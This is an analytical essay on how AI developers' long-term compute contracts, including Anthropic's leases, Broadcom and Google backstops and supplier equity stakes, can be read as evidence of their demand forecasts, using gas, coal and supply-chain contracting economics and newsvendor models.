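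The promise was worded about as strongly as possible, but the utilities escaped it because they had no legal authority to make it. An analyst should therefore check who signed a compute contract before studying its terms. Large companies clearly have the authority to buy computing, so a ruling like Washington's is unlikely. A more realistic risk is a valid promise from a company with little money of its own, such as the special-purpose company that owns the chips at Lake Mariner.

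### What the minimum and the term really measure

Economists who studied gas and coal contracts found that the minimum purchase and the length of the contract depend heavily on how much each side would lose if the deal ended, so a high minimum or a long term does not necessarily mean that the buyer expects enormous demand.

Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, asked what minimum would lead a buyer to refuse gas only when refusal made sense for both sides together. The logic is easiest to follow when the buyer must take a whole year's gas or none of it, and has no right to collect it later. Let p be the contract price per unit, m the minimum share, v what the gas is worth to the buyer, and s what the seller could get for it elsewhere. If the buyer takes the gas, it gains v − p per unit. If it refuses, it loses m × p. It therefore refuses when:

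v < (1 − m) × p

Refusal is better for the two sides together only when the gas is worth more elsewhere, which means v < s. The two conditions match when:

m = 1 − s/p

A seller needs a take-or-pay minimum equal to the share of the contract price it could not recover by reselling. That is 80% if it could resell at 20% of the contract price, and 30% if it could resell at 70%. The calculation does not use the buyer's demand forecast.

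Masten and Crocker tested the idea on contracts that gas well owners and pipelines signed between 1960 and 1982. Take-or-pay minimums were lower in fields with more pipelines, where a seller had other buyers. They were higher in fields with more independent sellers, where a seller who waited for a better buyer could lose gas to a neighbor's well.

Federal price ceilings also raised the minimums. Pipelines could not outbid one another on price, so they offered better terms instead, which added about six percentage points to the average minimum, according to *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996). The compute market has no price ceiling, but something similar could happen when suppliers are sold out and buyers make firmer promises to get a better place in the queue. A high minimum may then partly reflect scarcity.

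With the same expectations about AI, Anthropic signed both the easily canceled SpaceXAI deal and the binding Google minimum. SpaceX has said it could easily move the capacity to other customers, which under the formula is one explanation for the difference. Anthropic may also have wanted an easy exit from capacity it saw as a stopgap.

Contract length has a similar explanation. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987) studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. Western US power plants depend more on a particular mine than eastern plants do, because western mines are farther apart and their coal varies more. Western contracts ran 11 years longer on average, other things equal. Contracts for plants built at the mouth of a mine ran another 12 years longer, and each additional million tons of coal added 13 years.

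These results don't prove that dependence caused the longer contracts, because a utility may choose its plant and its contract together. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) partly avoids this problem by comparing how utilities bought coal before and after the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, and its results support the same theory.

Applied to compute, Joskow's finding means that the length of a 10-year lease on a building designed around one company's chips reflects how specialized the building is more than what the tenant expects from AI in year ten. Contract length also depends on uncertainty. In their earlier work on gas, Crocker and Masten estimated that the uncertainty following the 1973 oil embargo shortened contracts by about three years. A long contract may therefore suggest that both sides expect a fairly predictable market, though not necessarily a booming one.

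Coal also shows that not every bad contract ends in a gas-style settlement. When the market price of coal fell in the early 1980s, contract prices stayed high because formulas tied them to production costs. Some buyers and sellers renegotiated, but most of the contracts survived, perhaps because buyers feared legal sanctions.

### What a stressed compute buyer can do

Compute contracts have yet to face their hardest test, because payments generally start when the capacity arrives. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* expects much of the cash cost of contracts from 2025 and 2026 to fall in 2027 and 2028. It cites an estimate that OpenAI's committed compute costs would exceed 200% of its revenue at their peak in 2027, even under the company's own revenue plan. The same analysis finds about $375 billion of uncovered compute costs from 2026 through 2030. On those numbers, demand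 growing more slowly than planned would be enough to get a buyer into trouble.

A buyer in that position has five main options.

| Option | What it costs the buyer | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise capital | Shares in the company, or future interest | Investors can see the weak demand too |
| Renegotiate | A fee, a longer term, shares or a future purchase | The supplier must agree, and so may its lenders |
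| Sublet | The gap between the rent it owes and the rent it collects | The contract may forbid it, and prices may have fallen |
| Cite late delivery | The capacity that arrived late | The supplier must actually be late |
| Default | Access to computing, and perhaps the company | Creditors can sue or force a bankruptcy |

Buyers usually try to raise capital first because it leaves the contracts unchanged. This works best for a company whose growth has slowed but whose prospects still look good. If investors have lost faith in the whole industry, it may fail just when the buyer needs it.

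A developer with spare chips in late 2026 would easily sublet them, unlike the gas pipelines, which held expensive gas in a glut. But a slump that hurt one developer would probably hurt the others too, and several might then try to sublet at once. *Pop goes the compute?* (Owen, 2026), a lawyer's guide to data-center contracts, adds that tenants may abandon buildings that cannot power and cool newer chips.

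Late delivery gives a buyer the best legal way out of a take-or-pay contract, because delivering on time is the seller's side of the bargain described in *Universal Resources*. Construction delays are common. A buyer short of compute will usually tolerate them, but one with too much compute has a strong reason to enforce the deadline. Forecasters should therefore track how buyers respond to missed dates as well as how many dates suppliers miss.

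Judging by the gas record, renegotiation is the most likely outcome if a buyer cannot raise enough money. Gradient Flow also expects renegotiation and considers sudden default unlikely. Pipelines could stop paying first and negotiate later because they did not want the gas. An AI developer that stopped paying Google or Amazon, however, would risk losing the computing that runs its products, so it would probably have to start negotiating while it was still paying.

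### Where compute differs from gas

A gas producer with an unwilling buyer could leave the gas in the ground and sell it later. Looper argued that this is why producers could accept so little in settlements, and predicted that disputes over wind power would settle for much more because nobody can store unused wind. Unused computing is closer to wind, because the hours a chip sits idle are lost and newer chips reduce the value of its later hours.

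Delay therefore costs the supplier much more after it installs the chips than before. If the rental value of installed chips falls by 25% a year and a developer postpones its use of them by two years, leaving them idle, the supplier ends up selling hours worth only 56% of their original value. A supplier that has not yet bought the chips can agree to the same delay and buy newer ones later. Developers therefore have the most room to renegotiate early, and a commitment for 2030 is less binding in practice than one for chips already running, even if the two contracts have identical wording.

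Compute also has few buyers at the scale of these contracts. By Masten and Crocker's logic, that should raise minimums, since a supplier with an unused gigawatt has few other customers for it. But it also gives the buyer more leverage if the contract runs into trouble. A utility that lost one gas producer could find another, whereas a cloud company that bankrupted Anthropic would lose one of the few customers able to fill its data centers. The buyer has less leverage in a shortage, when its rivals would take the space.

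The third difference is that some suppliers own shares in their customers. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI. A small stake alone gives a supplier little reason to forgive a bill. If it owns 10% of its customer, it loses up to 10 cents of share value for each dollar it collects, so it still comes out about 90 cents ahead. But if collecting would destroy the customer, the supplier could lose more than it collects. If its 10% stake is worth $50 billion and forcing payment of a $10 billion bill would make the customer collapse, it would do better to postpone the bill or take more shares in place of cash.

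Suppliers that rely on borrowed money have much less freedom to renegotiate. CoreWeave cannot be as patient as Google, and its lenders may have to approve any change to a contract that backs a loan. A developer in trouble would probably get its first concessions from its richest suppliers.

Those concessions might be hard to spot. Gradient Flow notes that a company can describe a delay as "capacity rephasing" and a price cut as a new partnership. Suppliers' filings may give a better clue, because many suppliers state what share of their backlog they expect to turn into revenue within the next year or two. If that share drops while the total backlog holds steady, either construction has fallen behind schedule or a large customer has pushed back its start dates.

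## Finding out who loses if the forecast is wrong

When a supplier postpones or forgives a payment, it bears part of the cost of the developer's mistake. That weakens the disclosure claim, because a commitment is good evidence of the developer's private forecast only if the developer would lose money by expecting too much. Economists call such evidence a credible signal, meaning an action that a buyer with a weak forecast would find too expensive to copy.

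Supply chain researchers have worked on this problem for 25 years. A manufacturer often needs a supplier to build capacity before anyone knows what demand will be. The manufacturer knows its market better than the supplier does, but it has a reason to exaggerate demand, because it doesn't pay for the supplier's spare capacity. The supplier understands this and discounts the manufacturer's forecast.

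### Promises a pessimist would not make

*Contracting to Assure Supply* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2001) models a manufacturer and the only supplier of a component it needs. Only the manufacturer knows whether its market is strong or weak. It offers a contract, the supplier decides how much capacity to build, and the manufacturer places its final order once it knows more about demand.

In a small example, a buyer pays the supplier $6 a unit and resells at $10. Capacity costs the supplier $3 a unit, and production is free. Demand will be either 40 units or 100. An optimistic buyer has private evidence of an 80% chance that demand will be 100, while a pessimistic buyer has evidence of a 20% chance. The supplier can count on selling 40 units. If it thinks most buyers are pessimists, it will not risk building capacity for the other 60.

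Both buyers want those 60 units, which are worth an average of $192 to the optimist (60 × $4 × 80%) and $48 to the pessimist. The pessimist therefore has an incentive to pose as an optimist.

Now suppose a buyer promises to purchase at least 50 units. If demand turns out to be 40, it must pay $6 each for ten units it cannot sell. On average, this costs the optimist $12 and the pessimist $48. The promise wipes out the pessimist's whole gain from bluffing, and a slightly larger one would leave it worse off. The optimist still comes out about $180 ahead, and the supplier can safely build 100 units. A commitment is therefore credible when:

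- the pessimist's expected cost is greater than what it gains if the supplier believes it, and
- the optimist's expected cost is smaller than what it gains if the supplier believes it.

A flat fee of $48 would also deter the pessimist, but it would cost the optimist $48 instead of $12. The firm commitment is cheaper for the optimist because it costs money only when demand is low, which the optimist thinks is unlikely.

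The minimum a buyer promises to purchase is a poor guide to its forecast, though. The optimist expects to sell 88 units on average and the pessimist 52, so someone who took the 50-unit minimum as the buyer's forecast would mistake the optimist for the pessimist.

Cachon and Lariviere also studied options. Suppose an option on one unit costs $3 upfront and another $3 when the buyer uses it. Options on the extra 60 units would cost $180 upfront. Before subtracting that fee, the optimist expects to earn $336 from them and the pessimist $84, so only the optimist buys. But the supplier keeps the fee even if it builds nothing extra. Building the 60 units would cost it $180 and bring in only about $144 more, so it would do better not to build them.

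Options therefore work well only if the buyer can make the supplier build the capacity the buyer reserved. Otherwise the buyer has to rely on terms that affect its final order, such as a higher price or a firm commitment. Compute buyers are in a fairly strong position here, because a developer can see whether its capacity is running and usually pays only for what arrives.

### Advance orders that reveal the forecast

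Özer and Wei (2006), in *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information*, developed two contracts for the same problem. Under one, a capacity reservation contract, the buyer pays a fee to reserve capacity. In the example above, the supplier could offer 40 units with no fee or 100 units for a fee of $100. Only the optimist would pay, so the supplier would learn which buyer it was dealing with.

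Under an advance purchase contract, the buyer places a firm order before the supplier builds, and that order can reveal the forecast itself. In an example with the same prices, demand is equally likely to fall anywhere within 30 units of the buyer's forecast. A supplier that knew the forecast would build exactly that many units, because the last one would cost $3 and have an even chance of selling for $6.

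A buyer that overstated its forecast by one unit would get one more unit of capacity. It would have an even chance of needing that unit, for a profit of $4, so the lie would be worth $2. To remove the temptation, the larger advance order that goes with a larger forecast must also cost $2. An unsold unit costs the buyer $6, so the order has to reach the point where the last unit has a one-in-three chance of going unsold. That point is 10 units below the forecast. A buyer that expects to sell 200 units orders 190, one that expects 300 orders 290, and the supplier adds 10 to find the forecast. (Buyers near the bottom of the possible range can order less, because few weaker buyers exist to imitate them.)

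Outsiders rarely know the prices, resale values and range of possible demand that this calculation needs. They can usually conclude only that a buyer who made a firm commitment was optimistic enough to accept the risk.

### What happened when forecasts cost nothing

Chip makers routinely give their equipment suppliers non-binding forecasts. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers one of the largest chip makers and 78 of its suppliers from September 1999 to July 2001. The chip maker sent out "soft orders," which listed the machines it planned to buy over the next 24 months or more. It usually made an order firm only three to six months before it wanted delivery. A supplier that waited for the firm order would probably deliver late, but starting early risked leaving it with a machine nobody had bought.

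The data covered 3,031 orders. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm, and the chip maker canceled the rest. Suppliers took longer to deliver after the chip maker had canceled many recent orders or kept changing its delivery dates. The estimated effect of past cancellations was nearly six times as strong when the industry's bookings exceeded its shipments, probably because suppliers then had better uses for their capacity. The paper's estimates of the delay in days are hard to reconcile with one another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The chip maker also canceled more orders from suppliers that had delivered late.

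The cancellations do not prove that the chip maker exaggerated, because demand for chips collapsed toward the end of the period and an honest buyer would have canceled orders too. But the suppliers did distrust the forecasts. In a related study, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated that suppliers acted as if a cancellation cost them about twice as much as a delay, which led them to start work late.

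A good reputation can sometimes replace a binding promise. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that long relationships can keep forecasts honest, especially when the industry is stable and exaggeration is easy to detect. The AI industry is not stable, and a developer's letters of intent and gigawatt goals closely resemble soft orders. The 53% rate is not a reliable estimate for them because it comes from one buyer in one unusual period. The suppliers' reaction is more relevant. A developer that has abandoned several announced projects may have to offer firmer terms next time, and its commitments would then look more confident even if its forecast had not changed.

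### Who pays if Anthropic cannot

The models assume that the buyer can always pay for its mistakes. A real developer may not be able to, and much of the financing behind current deals addresses that possibility. The $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's leased chips, which Epoch AI describes, shows how lenders and suppliers divide the loss.

Senior lenders provide $30 billion, and Broadcom's backstop covers them. Of this, $24 billion earns 5.75% interest and $6 billion earns one percentage point more than US Treasury debt. Junior lenders provide the remaining $4.5 billion at 8.5%. They have no backstop, and after a default they receive nothing until the senior lenders have their money back.

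If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The table shows how much each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding, ignoring interest and sale costs.

| Chips sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
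|---|---|---|---|
| $33bn | $1.5bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20bn | $4.5bn | $10bn | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5bn | $29bn | $1bn |

The lenders release the money in stages and Anthropic's payments will reduce the debt over time, so the real exposure should be smaller.

The gap between 8.5% and 5.75% is an upper bound on how much Broadcom's support lowered the senior rate. The 5.75% lenders also have first claim on the chips, and the junior lenders absorb the first $4.5 billion of losses. Both protections would have lowered the senior rate even without Broadcom. On this $24 billion of debt, the 2.75-point gap comes to $660 million a year, so the backstop saves at most that much annually while all of the debt is outstanding.

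Google's backstops play a similar role for the buildings. They cover the five sites that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, where project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion. At Lake Mariner, Google's backstop takes effect only when each lease starts. Until then, TeraWulf and its lenders carry the construction risk, and TeraWulf has committed to fund the completion of the buildings. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support.

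The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest even though Google backs it. Epoch AI suggests that the rate reflects lenders' concerns about construction delays and the limits of Google's backing. A project's interest rate is therefore a poor measure of what lenders think of Anthropic alone.

These backstops protect lenders if Anthropic collapses. If demand disappointed but Anthropic stayed solvent, it would still owe every lease payment, and Broadcom and Google would pay nothing. The backstops also let a developer sign for more compute than lenders would otherwise have financed on the same terms, and a lender backed by Broadcom has less reason to examine Anthropic's forecast closely.

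Sometimes a large customer provides the backstop instead. A Nebius executive said on a panel, published by The Information as sponsored content, that Meta has committed to buy any chips the cloud provider does not sell to others. Meta carries the risk of weak demand, so the contract is better evidence of what Meta expects than of what Nebius's other customers expect.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

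In March and April 2026, Google and Amazon agreed to increase their stakes in Anthropic if the company met certain conditions. Zinner sets out the terms in the S-1.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request through December 2030. The additional money depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies and on revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Because the additional money is easiest to get when sales are strong, it offers Anthropic little protection if sales fall short of its forecast. A company that expected weak sales would also expect to receive less of this money, so the funding does not much weaken the compute contracts as evidence of what Anthropic expects.

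Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. That money could arrive even if sales are disappointing. It makes a large compute order easier to finance whether the buyer is optimistic or pessimistic, so the order is weaker evidence of what the buyer expects. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and can choose to recover them by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, which gives it some protection that other creditors lack.

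OpenAI's deals follow a similar pattern. Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon's cloud unit, according to Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals*. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes argues there that such suppliers are well protected, because cloud companies get paid first when a developer's revenue falls short. That is right if the shortfall is mild, since the developer still pays its bills and all its shareholders absorb the loss. In a collapse, Amazon could lose both its investment and the payments still due. This is a real possibility, as the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. OpenAI disputes the report.

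In AMD's deal with OpenAI, by contrast, the customer can acquire shares in its supplier. When the two companies announced a 6 GW chip agreement in October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in blocks as its purchases grow from 1 GW to 6 GW, provided AMD's share price also reaches set targets.

Avinadav and Shamir's *Partial Vertical Ownership, Capacity Investment and Information Exchange in a Supply Chain* models a buyer that owns part of its supplier. Ownership gives the buyer less reason to exaggerate demand, because it shares the supplier's loss on unneeded capacity. But ownership also makes advance orders cheaper, since part of each payment comes back to the buyer through its shares, so the buyer may need a larger order to convince the supplier. The combined effect can raise or lower the smallest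 order that convinces the supplier. In the earlier example, a 10% stake would lower it from 50 units to about 49.

OpenAI gets its AMD shares only by buying chips, so the warrants work more like a rebate than an ordinary stake. A rebate makes a large order weaker evidence that the buyer is optimistic about AI. This effect is limited because the warrants also depend on AMD's share price reaching set targets, and a buyer that privately expected an AI slump would not expect to collect much.

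### Discounting the signal

The more of the loss other companies carry, the larger a commitment has to be to mean the same thing. In the first example, the buyer had to promise 50 units to convince the supplier, 10 more than it was sure to sell. If someone else covers part of the cost of unsold units, the promise has to grow:

| Share of the loss others carry | Minimum that deters the pessimist |
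|---|---|
| None | 50 units |
| Half | 60 units |
| Three-quarters | 80 units |
| Nine-tenths | No minimum up to 100 units is enough |

This suggests a rule for reading real contracts:

signal value = firm commitment × (loss the developer bears ÷ total loss)

Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and, in a slump, could sublet the capacity for $40 billion, for a total loss of $60 billion. If the developer could cover $45 billion of that loss, its lenders and suppliers would lose the other $15 billion. If $15 billion of the developer's $45 billion had come from suppliers that invested in it because of the order, only $30 billion of the loss would fall on the developer and its other investors. That is half the total loss, so the $100 billion commitment should count as about $50 billion.

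The calculation depends on how severe a slump the analyst assumes. In a mild slump, the developer bears nearly the whole loss, so little discount is needed. In a collapse, the developer can lose no more than it has left, so the discount can be very large. An analyst should not subtract a backstop from the commitment, because a backstop determines whether the lenders or the supplier lose money after a default and doesn't change what the developer itself has to pay. Conditional investments should count only if they would still arrive in the slump.

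Even after a heavy discount, the contract is still useful evidence because the companies that carry the risk are putting their own money behind a forecast. The clearest example is the junior lenders in the chip deal, who have no backstop. Much of the financing came together in early 2026, when Anthropic had grown much less. If a default would wipe out their loan and the extra 2.75 percentage points of interest only cover expected losses, the lenders were allowing for a default chance of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. The figure would be lower if part of the extra interest is a return for taking risk, and higher if they expected to recover some of the money after a default.

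Lenders' and suppliers' confidence is limited evidence of AI progress. A lender earns 8.5% whether Anthropic's revenue doubles or grows tenfold, so it needs to believe only that Anthropic will be able to pay. A supplier is biased because it profits from the sale. If a chip company earned $10 billion on a deal and would lose $15 billion on its backstop after a default, it would expect to come out ahead as long as it put the chance of default below two-thirds.

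Lenders and suppliers may also know less than the developer. They can see its contracts and revenue but may not see its unreleased models, and some of their confidence comes from the developer's willingness to sign. Treating Anthropic's lease, the lenders' loan and Broadcom's backstop as three separate forecasts would then count much of the same information three times. Unsupported debt is the best check on this, because its lenders have no backstop and make no profit on the chips. It makes up 13% of the $34.5 billion. If that share rose in later deals and the interest rate on it fell relative to Treasury yields, that would show that outside investors' own confidence had grown.

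## Working out the demand a commitment implies

Once an analyst knows how much of a commitment is firm and who bears the loss, they can work out how much demand the buyer must have expected. The size of the order is only indirect evidence of this. A developer with high profit margins will order more than it expects to need, because running short costs it more than leaving some chips idle. A developer that could go bankrupt from one mistake will order less.

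### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this a newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must buy the morning's papers before knowing how many will sell. Suppose a developer must decide now how much capacity to reserve for 2029. Each unit costs c. A unit the developer uses brings in revenue of r, and one it doesn't need brings in s, from subletting or some other use, where s is less than c.

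Consider the last unit in the order. If demand exceeds the order, that unit earns r − c. If demand falls short, it loses c − s. The developer should keep adding units until the two possibilities balance. If F is the probability that demand falls below the capacity ordered, they balance when:

(1 − F) × (r − c) = F × (c − s)

Solving for F gives the rule:

F = (r − c) ÷ (r − s)

If a unit costs $1, earns $3 in use and is worth nothing idle, F is 2/3, so the developer should buy the amount that gives it a two-in-three chance of ending up with some idle capacity. The supplier in the earlier advance-purchase example followed the same rule. Its units cost $3 and sold for $6, so F was 1/2 and it built exactly the number in the buyer's central forecast.

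An order therefore reveals one percentile of the buyer's forecast, the 67th in the $1 example. Buyers with identical forecasts but different margins place different orders, so an outsider has to estimate r, c and s to infer much about demand from an order.

### Reading an order backward

Inferring the buyer's central forecast from one percentile also requires a guess about how uncertain the buyer is. For a fast-growing business, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which demand is as likely to exceed twice the median as to fall below half of it. The log standard deviation measures the distribution's spread, and a value of 0.8 means demand has roughly a two-thirds chance of landing between 45% and 223% of the median.

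If a developer orders 100 units with r = 3c and s = 0, the order is at the 67th percentile of its demand forecast, which is 0.43 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. With a spread of 0.8, the order is e^(0.43 × 0.8) ≈ 1.41 times the median, so median demand is about 71 units. The table repeats the calculation for other margins, resale values and spreads.

| Revenue per unit used | Resale value | Percentile | Median, spread 0.4 | Median, spread 0.8 | Median, spread 1.2 |
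|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c | 0 | 67th | 84 | 71 | 60 |
| 3c | 0.8c | 91st | 59 | 34 | 20 |
| 1.25c | 0 | 20th | 140 | 196 | 275 |

With a spread of 0.8, an order of 100 could come from a buyer whose median forecast is 34 or one whose median is 196. The first buyer can sublet unneeded capacity for 80% of its cost, so it orders almost three times its median. The second makes only 25 cents on each dollar of capacity it uses and loses the whole dollar on capacity it doesn't use, so it orders about half its median.

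It also matters whether an analyst quotes the median or the average. The average of a lognormal forecast is higher than its median because a few very good outcomes raise it. At a spread of 0.8 the average is 38% higher, so the buyer with a median of 71 has an average forecast of 98.

A spread of 0.8 is a reasonable starting point for capacity about two years away. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the company's 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. If he saw a 10% chance of revenue falling below that range and a 10% chance of it rising above, the spread one year ahead was about 0.36. Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds, so the spread over two years would be about 0.7. The range also turned out to be too low, as Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion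 a year by the third quarter of 2026. For capacity arriving in 2030, 0.8 is probably too small.

### Estimating margins and resale value

The 3c figure comes from a simplified model of an AI company that Amodei described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, so each dollar spent on serving brings in three dollars. The other half trains new models.

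If the company always matches each new dollar of serving capacity with a dollar of training, each dollar of total compute brings in only $1.50, F falls to one-third, and an order of 100 implies a median of about 141 instead of 71. An analyst has to decide whether the last unit ordered was only for serving customers or for the usual mix of serving and training. Most contracts don't show which, because they leave the split to the developer.

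Idle capacity also has value for research. In Amodei's account, a company that overestimates demand has more compute left for research, so it loses money but trains stronger models. Suppose spare chips are worth 60% of their cost as research machines. With r = 3c, the order of 100 then implies a median demand forecast of only about 46. A developer that values research highly can sensibly order far more capacity than it expects to sell.

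Short-term compute works in the opposite direction. The newsvendor rule assumes that a buyer with too little capacity loses the sale, but a developer can often rent more at short notice for a higher price. If that price is p, running short costs it only p − c per unit, and the rule becomes:

F = (p − c) ÷ (p − s)

At p = 1.5c and s = 0, F is one-third and the implied median is again 141. At p = 2c, the median is exactly 100. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 was a fallback of this kind. The amended filing, as Rijo quotes it, states that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, but does not give the difference.

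A customer that Anthropic turns away may go to a rival and stay there, so a shortage can cost more than one lost sale, which justifies a larger order. Loss-sharing also justifies a larger order, because it makes idle capacity cheaper for the buyer. If suppliers and investors carry half the loss on unneeded capacity, the order of 100 at r = 3c and s = 0 moves from the 67th percentile to the 80th, and the implied median drops from 71 to 51. A buyer may also want more capacity than anyone can supply. In a sold-out market, the order is therefore only the least the buyer wanted, and the buyer's forecast could be higher than the order implies.

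### When a mistake could bankrupt the buyer

The newsvendor rule counts a lost dollar as no worse than a dollar of missed profit, which is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss. Amodei's explanation to Patel of why Anthropic did not buy more compute shows a case where the rule does not fit.

Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion by late 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order the compute to support that revenue now. Amodei put the order at $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

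| Growth from $10bn | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Gap against a $1tn yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $100bn | $1tn | None |
| Fivefold each year | $50bn | $250bn | $750bn |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10bn | $100bn | $900bn |

Revenue that grew fivefold two years in a row, which would be extraordinary for almost any company, would still cover only a quarter of the compute bill. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would leave Anthropic bankrupt, and that "no hedge on earth" could save it. So Anthropic accepted the risk of being unable to serve all its customers and ended up supporting, in Amodei's words, "hundreds of billions, not trillions."

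The same reasoning gives a limit on how much a cautious buyer can order. Suppose it wants to survive if demand falls to some pessimistic level, D. It has savings of W to cover losses. The largest safe order is:

safe order = [(r − s) × D + W] ÷ (c − s)

A buyer that fears ruin orders the smaller of this limit and the newsvendor amount. With r = 3c, no resale value and no savings, the limit is three times the buyer's pessimistic demand, so an order of 100 would imply a pessimistic demand of about 33.

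An order limited by the fear of ruin would reveal very little about the buyer's central forecast. Suppose two developers both want to survive their 10th-percentile outcome, which is 33 for each. The first has a median of 93 and a spread of 0.8, and the second has a median of 155 and a spread of 1.2. Both order 100, although without the fear of ruin the first would order about 131 and the second about 260. If the second developer became more optimistic about the best outcomes, its order would not change, because the bad outcome sets the limit.

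In Amodei's example, a company that expects $1 trillion of revenue but has to survive a year's delay can safely commit to about $100 billion a year of compute. An analyst who treated that order as the company's central forecast would underestimate it by a factor of ten. But a company that expects $120 billion and is nearly certain of $100 billion could place the same order, so the order alone doesn't show whether the buyer's central forecast is much larger.

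Amodei has said that Anthropic follows this kind of policy. According to Sources, the company wants to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario," and its profit margins determine the size of the buffer. This matches the formula, in which a higher r raises the safe order for the same pessimistic case, so Anthropic's order can be much larger than its 10th-percentile demand. In the Patel interview, Amodei said the company had bought enough compute for fairly strong outcomes, but not for another full year of tenfold growth.

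These statements deserve some skepticism, since an executive has reason to sound prudent. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei again said the company estimates its compute needs conservatively, according to *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 界面. The third-quarter shortage fits the claim, but demand had already passed the top of Amodei's range from the previous December, so a much bolder buyer might have run short too.

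The largest technology companies have less reason to fear ruin. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $185 billion. Both have large profits from other businesses, so a bad forecast would hurt their earnings without threatening their survival. Their orders should therefore be closer to the newsvendor amount, and an order of the same size implies a different demand forecast from Amazon than from Anthropic.

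### The revenue Anthropic's schedule requires

The November 10 schedule of obligations puts about $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. To turn this into revenue, an analyst needs to know what share of revenue Anthropic can spend on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion and revenue was $16.96 billion, by Sean's account, so the share was 58%. The calculation is:

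revenue needed = yearly compute payments ÷ compute's share of revenue

$117 billion ÷ 0.58 = about $200 billion a year

An average of $200 billion a year through 2030 would be three times Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion. To reach that average with steady growth, revenue would have to rise by about 45% a year, to about $350 billion a year by the end of 2030. It grew 47% in the third quarter alone.

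The 58% share is a reasonable estimate of the break-even share because Anthropic came close to breaking even that quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. Its costs other than compute took about 45% of revenue, so it would have broken even with compute at 55%. But those other costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, they took about a third of revenue, leaving 67% for compute.

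| Compute's share of revenue | Basis | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Second quarter of 2026 | $244bn | 3.6 |
| 55% | Break-even on all third-quarter costs | $214bn | 3.2 |
| 58% | Third quarter of 2026 | $202bn | 3.0 |
| 67% | Break-even without the donation charge | $175bn | 2.6 |
| 100% | Nothing left for any other cost | $117bn | 1.7 |

At a lower share, the same bill requires more revenue and leaves the company more profitable. The 67% row is closest to the minimum for a company that wants to cover its running costs. The 48% row is closer to what a buyer hopes for, since companies usually sign contracts to make a profit. The third quarter's share was also unusually high because of the expensive short-term compute. If that compute cost 50% more than long-term capacity, buying it at long-term prices would have lowered the share to 48%,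 the same as in the second quarter.

The payments in the numerator may also not line up in time with the 58%, because the schedule lists when obligations fall due and the 58% comes from accounting expenses. The two can differ by several years. For example, the notes Anthropic can use to pay Broadcom move cash payments later. Averaging over more than three years reduces some of this mismatch, but an estimate for any single year would be much less reliable. The $200 billion is also an average over a period in which payments rise, so Anthropic would need less than that in 2028 and more in 2030.

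The first year of the schedule allows an earlier test. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, so keeping compute at 58% of revenue would require about $122 billion in revenue. Cape Fear Advisors set out two revenue paths for those four quarters. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, it totals $193.6 billion and compute costs 37% of it. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, revenue totals $81.7 billion and compute costs 87% of it. On this second path, growth nearly stops, leaving revenue at about $84 billion a year.

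Amodei argued on November 19 that $900 billion looks less enormous beside Anthropic's cash and yearly revenue. That is fair for the payments after 2030, which average $30 billion a year, because Anthropic was already spending on compute at a rate of $39 billion a year in the third quarter. The argument is harder to accept for the earlier payments, which average three times that rate.

### Contracts outside the schedule

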